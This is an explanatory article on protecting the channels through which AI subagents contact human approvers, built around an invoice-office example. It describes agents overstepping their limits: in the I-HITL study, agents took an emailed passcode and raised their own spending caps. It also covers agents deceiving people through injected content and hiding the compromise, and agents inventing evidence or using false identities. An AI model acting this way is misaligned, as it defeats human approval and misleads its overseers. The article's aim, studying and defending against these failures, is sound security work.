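# Securing the channels through which AI subagents contact humans against false alarms, persuasion and impersonation

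## How AI subagents contact people, and how the contact can be abused

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a step towards a goal, carries it out with tools (such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system), and looks at the outcome before planning the next step. Some deployments, so far mostly in software engineering, put several agents to work on one task. One model, the orchestrator, divides the task among other agents, called subagents, and collects their results. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, stresses that the orchestrator decides which agent does what, and in which order, while the task is running, rather than following a plan an engineer made beforehand.

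The accountable human is the person who answers for what a deployment of agents does and who may give it binding instructions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) want every agent to have such a person, answerable for its actions and for the limits on them. The approver is the person the system asks to allow or refuse a particular action. This is often the accountable human, though a large firm may split the two roles.

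A human-contact channel is any route by which an agent's words reach a person or a person's answer reaches an agent. When an agent uses one to put a matter before a human, the message is an escalation. It is either an alarm, which reports a danger or a suspected wrong, or an approval request, which asks the human to allow a stated action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule for when an agent should escalate:

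$$p_{\text{success}} < \tau \quad\text{or}\quad \text{the action is irreversible}\quad\text{or}\quad \text{cost} > B$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance that the action will succeed, $\tau$ is a threshold that the designer picks, and $B$ is the sum the agent may spend on its own. In a long task, the agent pauses, notifies the human by email or in a chat service such as Slack, and resumes when the human answers. An ordinary program can compare a cost with a budget or check whether an action is on a list of irreversible ones. But the model usually estimates the chance of success, and anything it has read can raise or lower that estimate.

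Attackers can abuse this contact through prompt injection, in which they plant text (injected content) in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) connects prompt injection with the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a caller with little authority induces a program with more authority to misuse it. Once agents can write to people, the deputy may be a human. For example, an outsider who has no access to a company's bank account writes something that an agent will read, the agent writes to someone who can release a payment, and that person releases it.

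### Why a subagent may need its own line to a human

In the simplest design, subagents report to an orchestrator, and only the orchestrator communicates with the human. Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, describes roughly this arrangement. A subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can process at one time), returns only a summary, and lacks the built-in tool for asking the user a question. This design gives the human a single point of contact, but the human then depends on the orchestrator to pass on every warning.

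The orchestrator can be mistaken. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of how a subagent's apparent identity sways an orchestrator, records a run in which the task included adding an unknown entry to a system file that controls where a computer sends its network traffic. One subagent refused, citing the security risk. The orchestrator then gave the step to another subagent, which called the change safe and made it. The experimenters had told one subagent to disregard the risk, so the run does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that an orchestrator can receive a correct warning and not pass it on. An outsider would have had trouble noticing this. As *SemaClaw* points out, nobody can observe an orchestrator's reasoning directly, and after a failure an engineer must reconstruct the whole record to find out whether the fault lay in how the task was divided,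 in a subagent's work or in the handoff.

An orchestrator can also stall. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classified 22% of the problems practitioners reported under orchestration and execution. In one report, the chain of agents stopped after the first; in another, the managing model did not seem to delegate to the other agents at all. The category also includes resource conflicts and design difficulties, so the 22% does not measure how often orchestrators stall. If a chain stops after the first agent, nobody receives any warning from that agent.

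The orchestrator may also be compromised. It reads whatever a subagent returns, so content injected into a supplier's letter can reach it through a subagent's summary. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of attacks staged by the company's own testers against deployed systems, describes a related weakness in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions and the orchestrator accepts the claim without checking it. A compromised orchestrator should not decide whether a warning about it reaches a human.

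### Why that line is exposed

A direct line to a human removes the dependence on the orchestrator but creates new problems. The subagent using it is often the agent closest to text written by outsiders, and Microsoft's testers found that planting such content was their most reliable way into a system. In a later post, Microsoft (2026) explained that an injection can bias the summary of a model that only summarises, but can trigger an action by an agent. A summarising subagent with a direct line to a human falls between the two. It can't make a payment itself, but a person may make one if its biased summary arrives as an urgent message.

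The message also gains credibility from the system that delivers it. The security firm Blue41 describes how an attacker could plant text in a payment description to influence what a bank's AI assistant told a customer. The resulting message appeared in the bank's application under the assistant's name and could refer to the customer's real transactions, which made it more convincing than most phishing emails.

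A subagent may also lack the context to judge what it reads. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write instructions for other agents, found prompts that looked clean but left out the background a subagent needed to evaluate or complete its work. A subagent reading one letter about a changed bank account may have no way to learn that the supplier announced the change by telephone last week, or that messages in the names of six other suppliers gave the same new account that morning. An honest subagent may therefore raise a false alarm or pass a fraud as routine, even without any injection.

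The orchestrator might have caught such an error, since it receives all the results and can compare them. A direct message skips that check. The designer therefore has to choose between routing messages through an orchestrator, which may block a true warning, and allowing direct messages, which may deliver planted text to a person. A gateway, meaning a program outside the agents' control that passes on their messages, can help by attaching facts the subagent cannot alter, such as which agent wrote the message and when, but it cannot tell whether the warning is true.

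### An invoice office and four failures

Suppose an invoice office runs one orchestrator and twenty subagents. Each subagent reads 100 supplier documents a day (invoices, credit notes and letters about new bank details), so together they read 2,000. One duty controller is both the accountable human and the approver, and has 60 minutes a day for messages from agents. If one document in a hundred leads to a message, the controller receives 20 messages a day and can spend three minutes on each. If one in ten does, the controller receives 200 and can spend 18 seconds on each.

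The office is a little ahead of common practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found agents that turn submitted documents into structured data, but outside programming they rarely found agents deliberately set up to coordinate.

Injected content can produce a false alarm. For example, a line hidden in an invoice could lead a subagent to report that criminals have taken over a genuine supplier's account. The controller then freezes payments to the supplier, and deliveries stop. The attacker needs no access to the payment system. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives a larger example from automated cyber defence, in which one agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. The agents downstream accept the alert as authoritative and cut off networks and services that were not under threat.

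False alarms can also arise without an attacker, and agreement between agents is weak evidence that an alarm is real. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. If o3 had invented a security breach instead, the controller would have received four matching reports of it.

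An approval request can persuade a person to authorize something harmful. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because the system has verified the policy requirements. A false entry in the agent's memory has distorted that verification, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment. Everything about the approval is genuine except the description of what it allows. People also fall for compromised agents in controlled studies, including *Are You Sure?* (2026).

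An attacker can pose as the accountable human and deceive the agent into treating an outsider's words as a binding instruction or as the controller's reply. *OWASP FinBot Lab*, a security workshop (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), gives a crude example in which an agent approves a $50,000 invoice because the invoice's description contains a claim that the chief financial officer has already approved it. Nothing establishes who wrote the claim, and the agent has no reason to trust a supplier's paperwork about its employer's decisions.

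A true alarm can be lost or disbelieved. An orchestrator may drop it, as in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, or a compromised agent with access to the ticket queue may close it. It may also arrive intact but be disbelieved because the controller has already looked into nineteen false ones that morning. An attacker can get a warning ignored by flooding, which means causing so many messages that the important one gets no attention. This failure is the hardest to notice because the controller can't tell a lost warning from the absence of one. Filtering out false alarms can make the problem worse, since a stricter filter also stops more true ones.

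### Where the risk sits in OWASP's list

Security teams often organise their work around lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its rankings of weaknesses in web software. On 9 December 2025 OWASP (2025) published a top ten for agentic applications, with contributions from more than 100 specialists. Two of its categories directly concern how agents' contact with people can be abused.

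Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) covers the persuasive approval request. Microsoft's guide to Copilot Studio, its agent-building product, describes it as abuse of users' trust and deference to authority to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information. Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) covers messages between agents that an attacker can forge, alter or replay because nothing verifies the sender or the content. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement of the list by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, ties ASI07 to forged messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents, and ASI09 to polished explanations that led operators to approve harmful actions. Two other relevant entries are agent goal hijack (ASI01), which is how injected content first redirects an agent, and cascading failures (ASI08), under which Sotiropoulos places the false alert in cyber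 defence.

The fit is imperfect. ASI07 concerns traffic between agents, whereas a forged reply from the controller purports to come from a person. The same protections ought to apply to that reply: checking the sender, detecting alterations and rejecting old messages that someone sends again. ASI07 also covers a true alarm that an attacker intercepts, but none of the ten headings clearly covers one that a busy controller disbelieves. A team that works through the list heading by heading could therefore finish without considering what happens to its true alarms.

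### Listing every route

The first practical task is to list every route between agents and people, including unofficial ones. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic withholds the question tool from subagents, but a subagent running in the background keeps every tool that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. If one of those services posts to a chat or sends email, the subagent can contact people, even if no one intended it to.

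To find the channels between agents and people, a designer can trace each tool and password an agent holds to see whether its output reaches a person. The designer can then work backward from each place where an agent looks for a human's answer to everyone who could put an answer there. Comments on shared documents, calendar invitations and the free-text field of a ledger entry are easy to overlook.

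For each route, the designer asks who can write to it, who can read it, who can answer on it, and what the human does next. Anyone who can write to the route can raise a false alarm. Anyone who can read it can see whatever it carries, including passcodes, and anyone who can answer on it can forge an approval. How much damage these abuses do depends on what the human does next.

The answers should describe what a compromised agent could do, regardless of what its designers intended. An agent's reach is everything it could read, write or answer if compromised: its tools, its host (the computer it runs on), its chat and any mailbox it can open. Human approval protects something only if the agent cannot give that approval itself, and many approval steps in use today fail that condition.

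Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, tested one of them. They gave an agent a web browser, access to a user's email and a digital wallet from the payments company Circle. The wallet had a daily spending cap of 0.01 USDC (about one US cent). Raising the cap required entering a one-time passcode that Circle emailed to the owner. The agent's task was to pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each, more than the cap allowed in a day. Its instructions were to act only on the user's wishes and to treat emails as data, and they did not mention the cap or how to change it.

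The researchers ran ten models twenty times each. With no attacker present, nine of the ten took the passcode from the inbox and raised their own cap in at least one run. When the researchers added an email urging the agent to raise the cap, the number fell to seven, because some models recognised the injection. In other runs, the researchers asked the agent only to summarise an inbox containing emails from an outsider posing as the user. Five models raised the cap and paid the outsider.

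Once in twenty runs is a low threshold, and the rates varied considerably between models, but a spending control has to work every time. The more capable models were not reliably safer. Circle's own service enforced the approval step, but the passcode went to a mailbox the agent could open. Circle now warns its customers against this configuration.

The invoice office could easily have made the same mistake. Suppose its agents share one chat account, one login to the ticket system and the accounts mailbox to which suppliers send their documents, and that the approval dialog runs on the same server as the agents. The inventory then looks like this:

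| Route | Who can write to it | Who can read it | Who can answer on it | What the controller does next | Within the agents' reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team chat | Staff; all agents, through one account | Staff; all agents | Staff; all agents | Answers a question or looks into a warning | Writing, reading, answering |
| Accounts mailbox | Anyone with the address, suppliers included; all agents | Controller; clerks; all agents | Anyone who can open the mailbox | Confirms new bank details by reply | Writing, reading, answering |
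| Ticket queue | Staff; all agents | Staff; all agents | Staff; all agents, which can also close tickets | Holds or releases an invoice | Writing, reading, answering |
| Pager | The ticket system, whenever a ticket is marked urgent | Controller | Controller, on a separate phone | Drops other work and opens the ticket | Writing only, through an urgent ticket |
| Approval dialog | Orchestrator, which copies in a subagent's reasons | Controller; orchestrator | Controller; any program in control of the server | Releases a payment | Writing and reading; answering too, if an agent gains control of the server |
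| Daily summary | Orchestrator, from the subagents' results | Controller; office manager | Nobody | Decides what to check tomorrow | Writing only, which includes leaving things out |

Text from a supplier's document can influence all six routes, at least indirectly. In the chat, the mailbox and the ticket queue, an agent could also give the answer that should come from the controller. The approval dialog is less safe than it looks. Breckenridge and colleagues observe that when agent software pauses for permission, the approval is just a signal from code on the same machine, so an agent that gains control of the machine can produce the signal itself.

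The controller's phone is the only device in the table from which no agent can answer. This currently helps little, because pressing the button on the pager confirms only that the controller has seen the page. The controller then moves from the paging channel, which agents can only trigger, to the ticket, where agents can write, read and answer.

The approval dialog and the mailbox where the controller confirms bank details seem the best places to begin repairs, because a forged answer in either can lead the controller to send money to a thief, while one in the chat may just waste a morning.

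The table also goes out of date whenever someone connects a new tool. Microsoft describes a finance team whose agent handles supplier invoices using a list of approved vendors, an Outlook connection and an outside service that validates bank details. In that example, the attack comes through the text describing what a tool is for, which the agent reads along with its other input. If the invoice office had connected the same service, the service operator's words, like the suppliers', could have reached the controller by any of the six routes.

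## Why approvers believe a compromised agent

Moving the approval dialog off the agents' server would stop an agent from approving its own request, but the controller could still approve a fraud because the agent's explanation sounded right. How often that happens depends on how people treat requests from software they have delegated work to, and several recent experiments offer evidence on this.

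### How delegation differs from phishing

Most office workers have learned to distrust an email from an unknown address asking them to pay a supplier's invoice into a new bank account. But suppose the invoice office's own agent reports that it has processed the supplier's letter, matched it to an open invoice and needs one click to release the payment. Even though the same criminal may have written both the email and the letter, the duty controller is more likely to believe the agent because they gave it the task and have been waiting for it to finish.

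*Are You Sure?* describes this as a change in the question people ask, from "Is this safe?" when they read unsolicited mail to "Is this done?" when they have delegated a task. The paper calls the attack agent-mediated deception. Much of the usual advice about phishing is to check the sender carefully, which doesn't help when the sender is genuine.

Users scrutinize their own agent less than they do a stranger. People do turn down pushy strangers, as a software maintainer did in July 2026 when an agent being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used false identities to press for approval of its code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Attackers can also make a compromised agent's report to its user look routine. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the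 harmful action and also concealed the compromise in its final response.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for trusting an automated system's output too much and checking it too little. People showed this bias long before language models existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues (1999), in which participants followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a later study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, even though they were trained to judge the case on their own.

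Human colleagues also give clues about their uncertainty that agents don't. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that people admit when they don't know something and hedge in ways their colleagues learn to read. A controller who has worked with a clerk for years may notice that the clerk is unsure about a letter. Language models write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds, so an agent that has accepted a forged letter writes as smoothly as one that has read a real one. The confidence that models express is also a poor guide to their reliability.

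### What the HAT-Lab experiment measured

The main evidence on how often people notice a compromised agent comes from HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a simulated workplace built for *Are You Sure?*, a paper published in February 2026. The study recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Of these, 89% had a degree, 39% worked in IT or technical jobs, and about half used language models every day.

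Each person worked through three of nine tasks with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and every task contained an attack. In one, hidden text in a job applicant's CV led the agent to overrate the applicant. In another, a tampered questionnaire led a medical agent to report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. A travel-booking agent added $10 to one company's fares because an attacker had put that instruction in the description of a rival's booking tool. In other tasks, the agent recommended a malicious software package, or an email made it send out personal data and then delete the evidence.

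Each participant saw one of three warnings. A static notice appeared once, at the start. A persistent reminder put an icon and a short caution beside every reply. An interrupting alert opened a dialog when the agent's output was suspicious and blocked work until the participant acknowledged it. After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The researchers counted "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk.

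| Warning | Perceived a risk, overall | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Noticing that something is odd is easier than saying what it is. Participants correctly described the attack 2.7% of the time with the static notice and 17.2% of the time with the interrupting alert.

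The paper's abstract presents 8.6% as a share of participants, but the arithmetic fits a share of tasks. The results table lists 183, 60 and 60 in brackets beside the overall rates, and another table labels the same numbers as users. No whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%, but 183 people doing three tasks each make 549 attempts, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The other two rates match exactly, at 36 and 45 of 180 attempts. The result is less bleak when counted by person. The researchers class 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks.

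A more serious problem is that the paper reports inconsistent group sizes. Its description of the method gives 101, 103 and 99 people, about what random assignment to three groups would produce, but its results use 183, 60 and 60. If the groups differed in some way that affects alertness, the comparison between warnings would be unreliable. If the results are correct as printed, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the static notice and the other two warnings, but it could easily explain the gap between the reminder and the alert, which is nine detections in 180 attempts.

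Every task contained an attack, so the experiment also can't show how often people would have answered "unsure" about an honest agent. A warning might make people more doubtful about everything, but the rise in correct descriptions suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. Even with the best of the three warnings, participants missed three-quarters of the attacks.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. When the agent wrote cover letters, the share of participants who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% under the static notice to 40% under the alert. The attack put the German spelling "Universität" into an English letter, which is easy to spot. For web searches, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%. It reached only 15% for travel bookings and for email, where participants had to compare itineraries or judge whether a message was authentic. If the researchers divided the 60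 people evenly, only about twenty saw the alert in any one task, so the figures for each task are rough.

Participants who received the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warning as a sign that the system was well protected. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Only 24% of the people who received the static notice remembered seeing it.

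### Expertise and scepticism

Technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants under all three warnings, and also did worse on the tasks closest to their own work. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. When a misleading comment in a program distorted the agent's code review, 9.1% of professionals noticed, compared with 13.5% of the others. The researchers call this the expert's paradox, and suggest that professionals judged the quality of the agent's output but trusted the process that produced it.

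Technical knowledge gave no visible protection in the experiment, but the data don't establish that it does harm. Under the static notice, the published rates correspond to 14 detections in 207 attempts by professionals and 33 in 342 by everyone else, a difference that chance could produce. The experiment also provides little evidence about experts in other fields, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, a financial controller who has spent twenty years reading invoices might be better at detecting a forged one.

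Scepticism looks more useful. Participants who said they relied on their own judgment to assess the agent's output noticed 19.6% of attacks, compared with 14.1% for the whole sample. People who perceived an attack had trusted AI slightly less at the start (3.68 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.96 for the rest) and were more likely to have seen AI systems go wrong before.

But participants were asked about their judgment after the task, when those who had spotted a problem had good reason to say they had used it. Participants' descriptions of their own habits did not predict how many attacks they noticed. Under the static notice, those who had said beforehand that they often double-check AI output noticed 8.26% of attacks, and those who had said they rarely do noticed 8.22%. A sceptical habit probably helps, but a manager can't find sceptical approvers by asking people how careful they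 are.

### From believing an agent to approving an action

HAT-Lab's participants were using an agent to finish a task of their own, rather than answering escalations on duty. A controller might do better, because approving payments is their job, they answer for the result, and the request names a particular action to examine. But a controller might also do worse, because they may see two hundred requests a day, nearly all of them honest, and may know little about the work behind any one of them. The 8.6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of frauds a controller would catch.

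*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied a setup closer to an approval channel. Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond anything the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. The prompts described each action in neutral words and did not recommend approval.

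This group approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions. Much of that came from one action, a phone call to an airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Excluding the call, they still approved about a third. Twelve let the agent read their recent bank transactions, and eleven let it buy a $25 lounge pass. Some may have wanted these actions, particularly as the money was imaginary, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. But there was no attacker and no persuasive text. Participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds on each.

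Text written to persuade could raise those numbers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the other experiment, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

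The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters they had coached. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants could hardly tell which were false.

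Changing someone's opinion in a chat differs considerably from getting a payment approved. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and participants lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas a controller usually reads a single message and puts an employer's money at risk. The charity experiment is closer because people gave up real money, but they could lose at most £1, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that results may differ at higher stakes. The effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. That fading offers little protection here, since a payment goes out as soon as the controller approves it.

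Neither experiment tested a persuasive message attached to a harmful approval request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates such attacks, in which a harmless-looking summary exploits the reviewer's automation bias. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* reports that DeepMind's researchers consider attacks on the human behind an agent largely unexplored. For now, designers have to rely on related evidence.

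### Rules for requests and warnings

If longer messages are more persuasive, the channel should limit how much an agent can write. A request to change bank details could consist of fixed fields for the supplier, the old and new accounts, the amount due and a reason chosen from a short list. The gateway should fill in the facts from the payment itself where it can. The form should still include a small box for the agent's own words, because a true warning may not fit the fields, but the screen should label that text as the agent's and show it last.

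On a busy day the controller also has only 18 seconds for each message, enough to read 72 words at 240 words a minute. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study typically wrote replies that would take over a minute to read. A controller faced with a page of argument will skim it, and may approve the request because the page looks thorough.

Short text reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The constrained AI was still about as persuasive as a coached debater, and the experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a word limit. A tidy layout can also make people overconfident. One of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve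 their accuracy.

Urgency and appeals to authority should prompt a check. Dykstra describes how an attacker can get a person to approve an action that the agent has framed as urgent, and can time the attempt for when alerts are already piling up. His argument is conceptual and he ran no experiment, but the rule takes little effort to follow. Some real requests are urgent, so the office can move them up the queue while still requiring the same check. If a message claims that the chief financial officer has already agreed, the controller should look for the officer's approval in the payment system or ask the officer. The rule won't catch an attacker who writes calmly, so a lack of pressure is no reason to trust a request more.

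Warnings should interrupt the approver's work and offer a quick check that could expose the fraud. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they were about as confident when they missed defects as when they found them. Similarly, in the invoice office, rereading the supplier's letter wouldn't help the controller detect a forgery. Calling the supplier on a number the office had before the letter arrived would show whether the letter was genuine, and the warning could display that number.

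A three-minute call takes as long as ten ordinary messages, so the office can't demand one for everything. It could require a call only for payments to an account it has never paid before. A simple program can apply that test without having to recognise suspicious text, some of which any system would miss. Interrupting the controller for routine payments as well would cause approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's care as requests accumulate.

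### Whether training approvers is enough

A firm might prefer to train its controllers rather than change its software, and HAT-Lab offers some support for this. Over 90% of participants who perceived an attack under the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious with agents in future, and the researchers propose using the platform as a kind of flight simulator for security training. Earlier experience also seemed to help. Under the static notice, people who had seen or heard of AI failures, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for those who hadn't.

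However, the 90% figure measures what people said they would do. The researchers didn't bring participants back to see whether they caught more attacks, and the figure leaves out everyone who had noticed nothing, the group most in need of training. In the same experiment, participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous of the nine, yet they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Participants with experience of AI failures detected attacks twice as often, but they still missed nine in ten.

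Suppose training worked far better than anyone has shown, and a controller caught 90% of fraudulent requests. An attacker who could get ten of them in front of the controller would still have a 65% chance of at least one approval ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$), if the outcomes were independent. In practice, catching one might put the controller on guard and lower the odds, but only if the controller could see that the requests were connected. A patient attacker would therefore spread them over several months and suppliers.

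Training is more promising when it teaches a particular action, such as phoning the number on file before paying a new account. The controller can do this at a recognisable moment without having to spot a forged letter, whereas general suspicion of the agent requires constant alertness through two hundred messages, most of them honest. The office can use drills to find out whether people make the call. The gateway can also block the payment until the controller has recorded the call, so that a tired controller can't skip it by clicking quickly.

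## Establishing which agent sent a message and what it had read

A gateway can hold a payment until the controller has phoned the supplier, but applying rules like that requires knowing which agent sent the request and what information it is based on. The invoice office can't tell, because its agents share their logins. A message about Tuesday's credit notes could come from any of them, or from an outsider who has obtained the password.

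*AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents identities of their own and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords that one program presents to another. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that such a key does not prove who is using it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

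### Signing a message, step by step

The identity has to belong to one running subagent, not to the model, because all twenty subagents may run the same model with the same instructions. Cloud engineers already give each running program, or workload, its own identifier. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents and requires exactly one identifier for each. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a related draft from Anthropic, uses identifiers that the platform never reassigns. If identifiers were reused, an investigator could confuse Tuesday's subagent 14 with a different one that started under the same name on Wednesday.

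Any program can write any identifier into a message, so an identifier alone does not prove who sent it. When the orchestrator starts a subagent, a separate program (the issuer) supplies a secret key and a certificate linking the matching public key to the subagent's identifier. The issuer can first check evidence about the subagent's software and the machine it runs on. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an arrangement in which the orchestrator requests the credential and the issuer compares the request with the maximum permissions allowed to the application. The agents must not be able to control the issuer, since an agent that did could impersonate all the others.

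The key goes to the runtime, the ordinary program that passes text to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to credentials, because injected content could lead it to disclose them. They also require every credential to expire. If the office's keys last an hour and the runtime renews them automatically, a thief who copies one can use it for at most an hour.

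Hiding the key from the model prevents theft but not misuse, because a runtime that signs whatever the model writes will also sign what a misled model writes. Bu (2026), commenting on the draft on an IETF mailing list, argued for separating the component that uses credentials from the planner that reads and writes natural language, so that the credential component still enforces a narrow policy when injected content confuses the planner. In the office, the signing component could accept only messages to the gateway about the subagent's own documents. It should also run on a separate machine from the shared server, because an agent that took over that server could otherwise use all twenty keys. Special hardware can stop an intruder from copying a key, but an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to make the hardware sign messages.

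For each message, the signing component computes

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k\big(\text{agent},\ \text{task},\ \text{recipient},\ \text{time},\ n,\ H(\text{text})\big)$$

where $k$ is the secret key, $n$ is a number the subagent never uses twice, and $H(\text{text})$ is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the text. Without the hash, an attacker could attach a genuine signature to different words.

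The gateway makes five checks before a human sees anything:

| The gateway checks that | This excludes |
|---|---|
| The signature fits the public key in a current certificate | Senders without a key, altered messages and expired keys |
| The message names this gateway as its recipient | A message meant for another system |
| The time is within the last five minutes | An old message that someone sends again |
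| It has not seen $n$ from this agent before | A recent message that someone sends again |
| The issuer assigned this task to this agent | An agent that strays into another's work |

The gateway needs to store each $n$ for only five minutes, since the time check rejects older messages. The signed tokens in Kasselman and colleagues' draft contain similar fields, including the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique identifier.

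The signature is still needed when the connection is encrypted and both ends prove their identity as it opens. Companies often place proxies and load balancers between programs, and these end one connection and open another. The connection to the gateway would then identify only the last machine in the chain, whereas the signature travels with the message and still identifies the agent that sent it.

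The gateway shouldn't silently discard messages that fail a check, because a true alarm could fail one if a clock is slow or a renewal is late. It can set them aside and notify the controller, without repeating their text, that messages bearing subagent 14's name are failing verification. It should send one notice for any number of failures, so that a forger can't flood the controller with notices.

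### Recording who started the subagent, and for what

A valid signature identifies subagent 14, but the controller also needs to know what the subagent is for, which a delegated credential records. Many firms already use OAuth 2.0 to give a program limited access on a person's behalf. It is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access someone's account. An OAuth token can name both the person and, in an "actor" entry, the program acting for them.

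In the office, the credential might record that subagent 14 works for the duty controller, that the orchestrator started it at 08:55, and that its task covers documents 1,301 to 1,400. It might also limit the subagent to reading those documents and writing to the gateway, with both the task and the permissions ending at 18:00. If the subagent then asks the controller to pay the invoice in document 212, the gateway can detect that the request falls outside its task. Otsuka and colleagues add that permissions must narrow with each delegation, so that no subagent acquires powers the controller never granted.

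*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) describes three attacks that such a credential must resist. An attacker may alter it in transit, invent the user or agent it names, or reuse a genuine credential for a different delegation. The issuer's signature protects against the first two, and including the agent and task in the signed content protects against the third.

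The researchers' own system has the user create each credential with a face scan, so an orchestrator can't delegate on its own authority. Subagents created during a task must therefore keep going back to the user, and the researchers suggest requiring the scan only for critical tasks. If the invoice office started a new subagent for each of its 2,000 documents, a controller who spent the whole 60 minutes authorising them would have 1.8 seconds for each. For routine work, the issuer would have to create credentials within limits that the controller set in advance.

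Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one delegation well but lacks a way to chain several. The office already has two, from the controller to the orchestrator and from the orchestrator to the subagent. This is manageable within one firm, because a single issuer can keep the full chain in its own records and the office can forbid subagents to start further agents. If a subagent belonged to another company, the office would depend on that company's records, which might use a different format.

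The credential is also reliable only if the information in it is accurate. Kasselman and colleagues leave open how to translate a task described in natural language into a set of permissions. A compromised orchestrator could describe a task misleadingly, so the issuer should take the document numbers from the office's intake system, not from the orchestrator's description. The orchestrator could still start a new subagent with false instructions and obtain a validly signed message from it. A record showing that the orchestrator started that subagent would help an investigator afterwards but might not help the controller in time.

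The credential also does not settle who is liable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. The office still has to record that the duty controller is the accountable human and make sure the controller has agreed.

### Why an authentic message can be false

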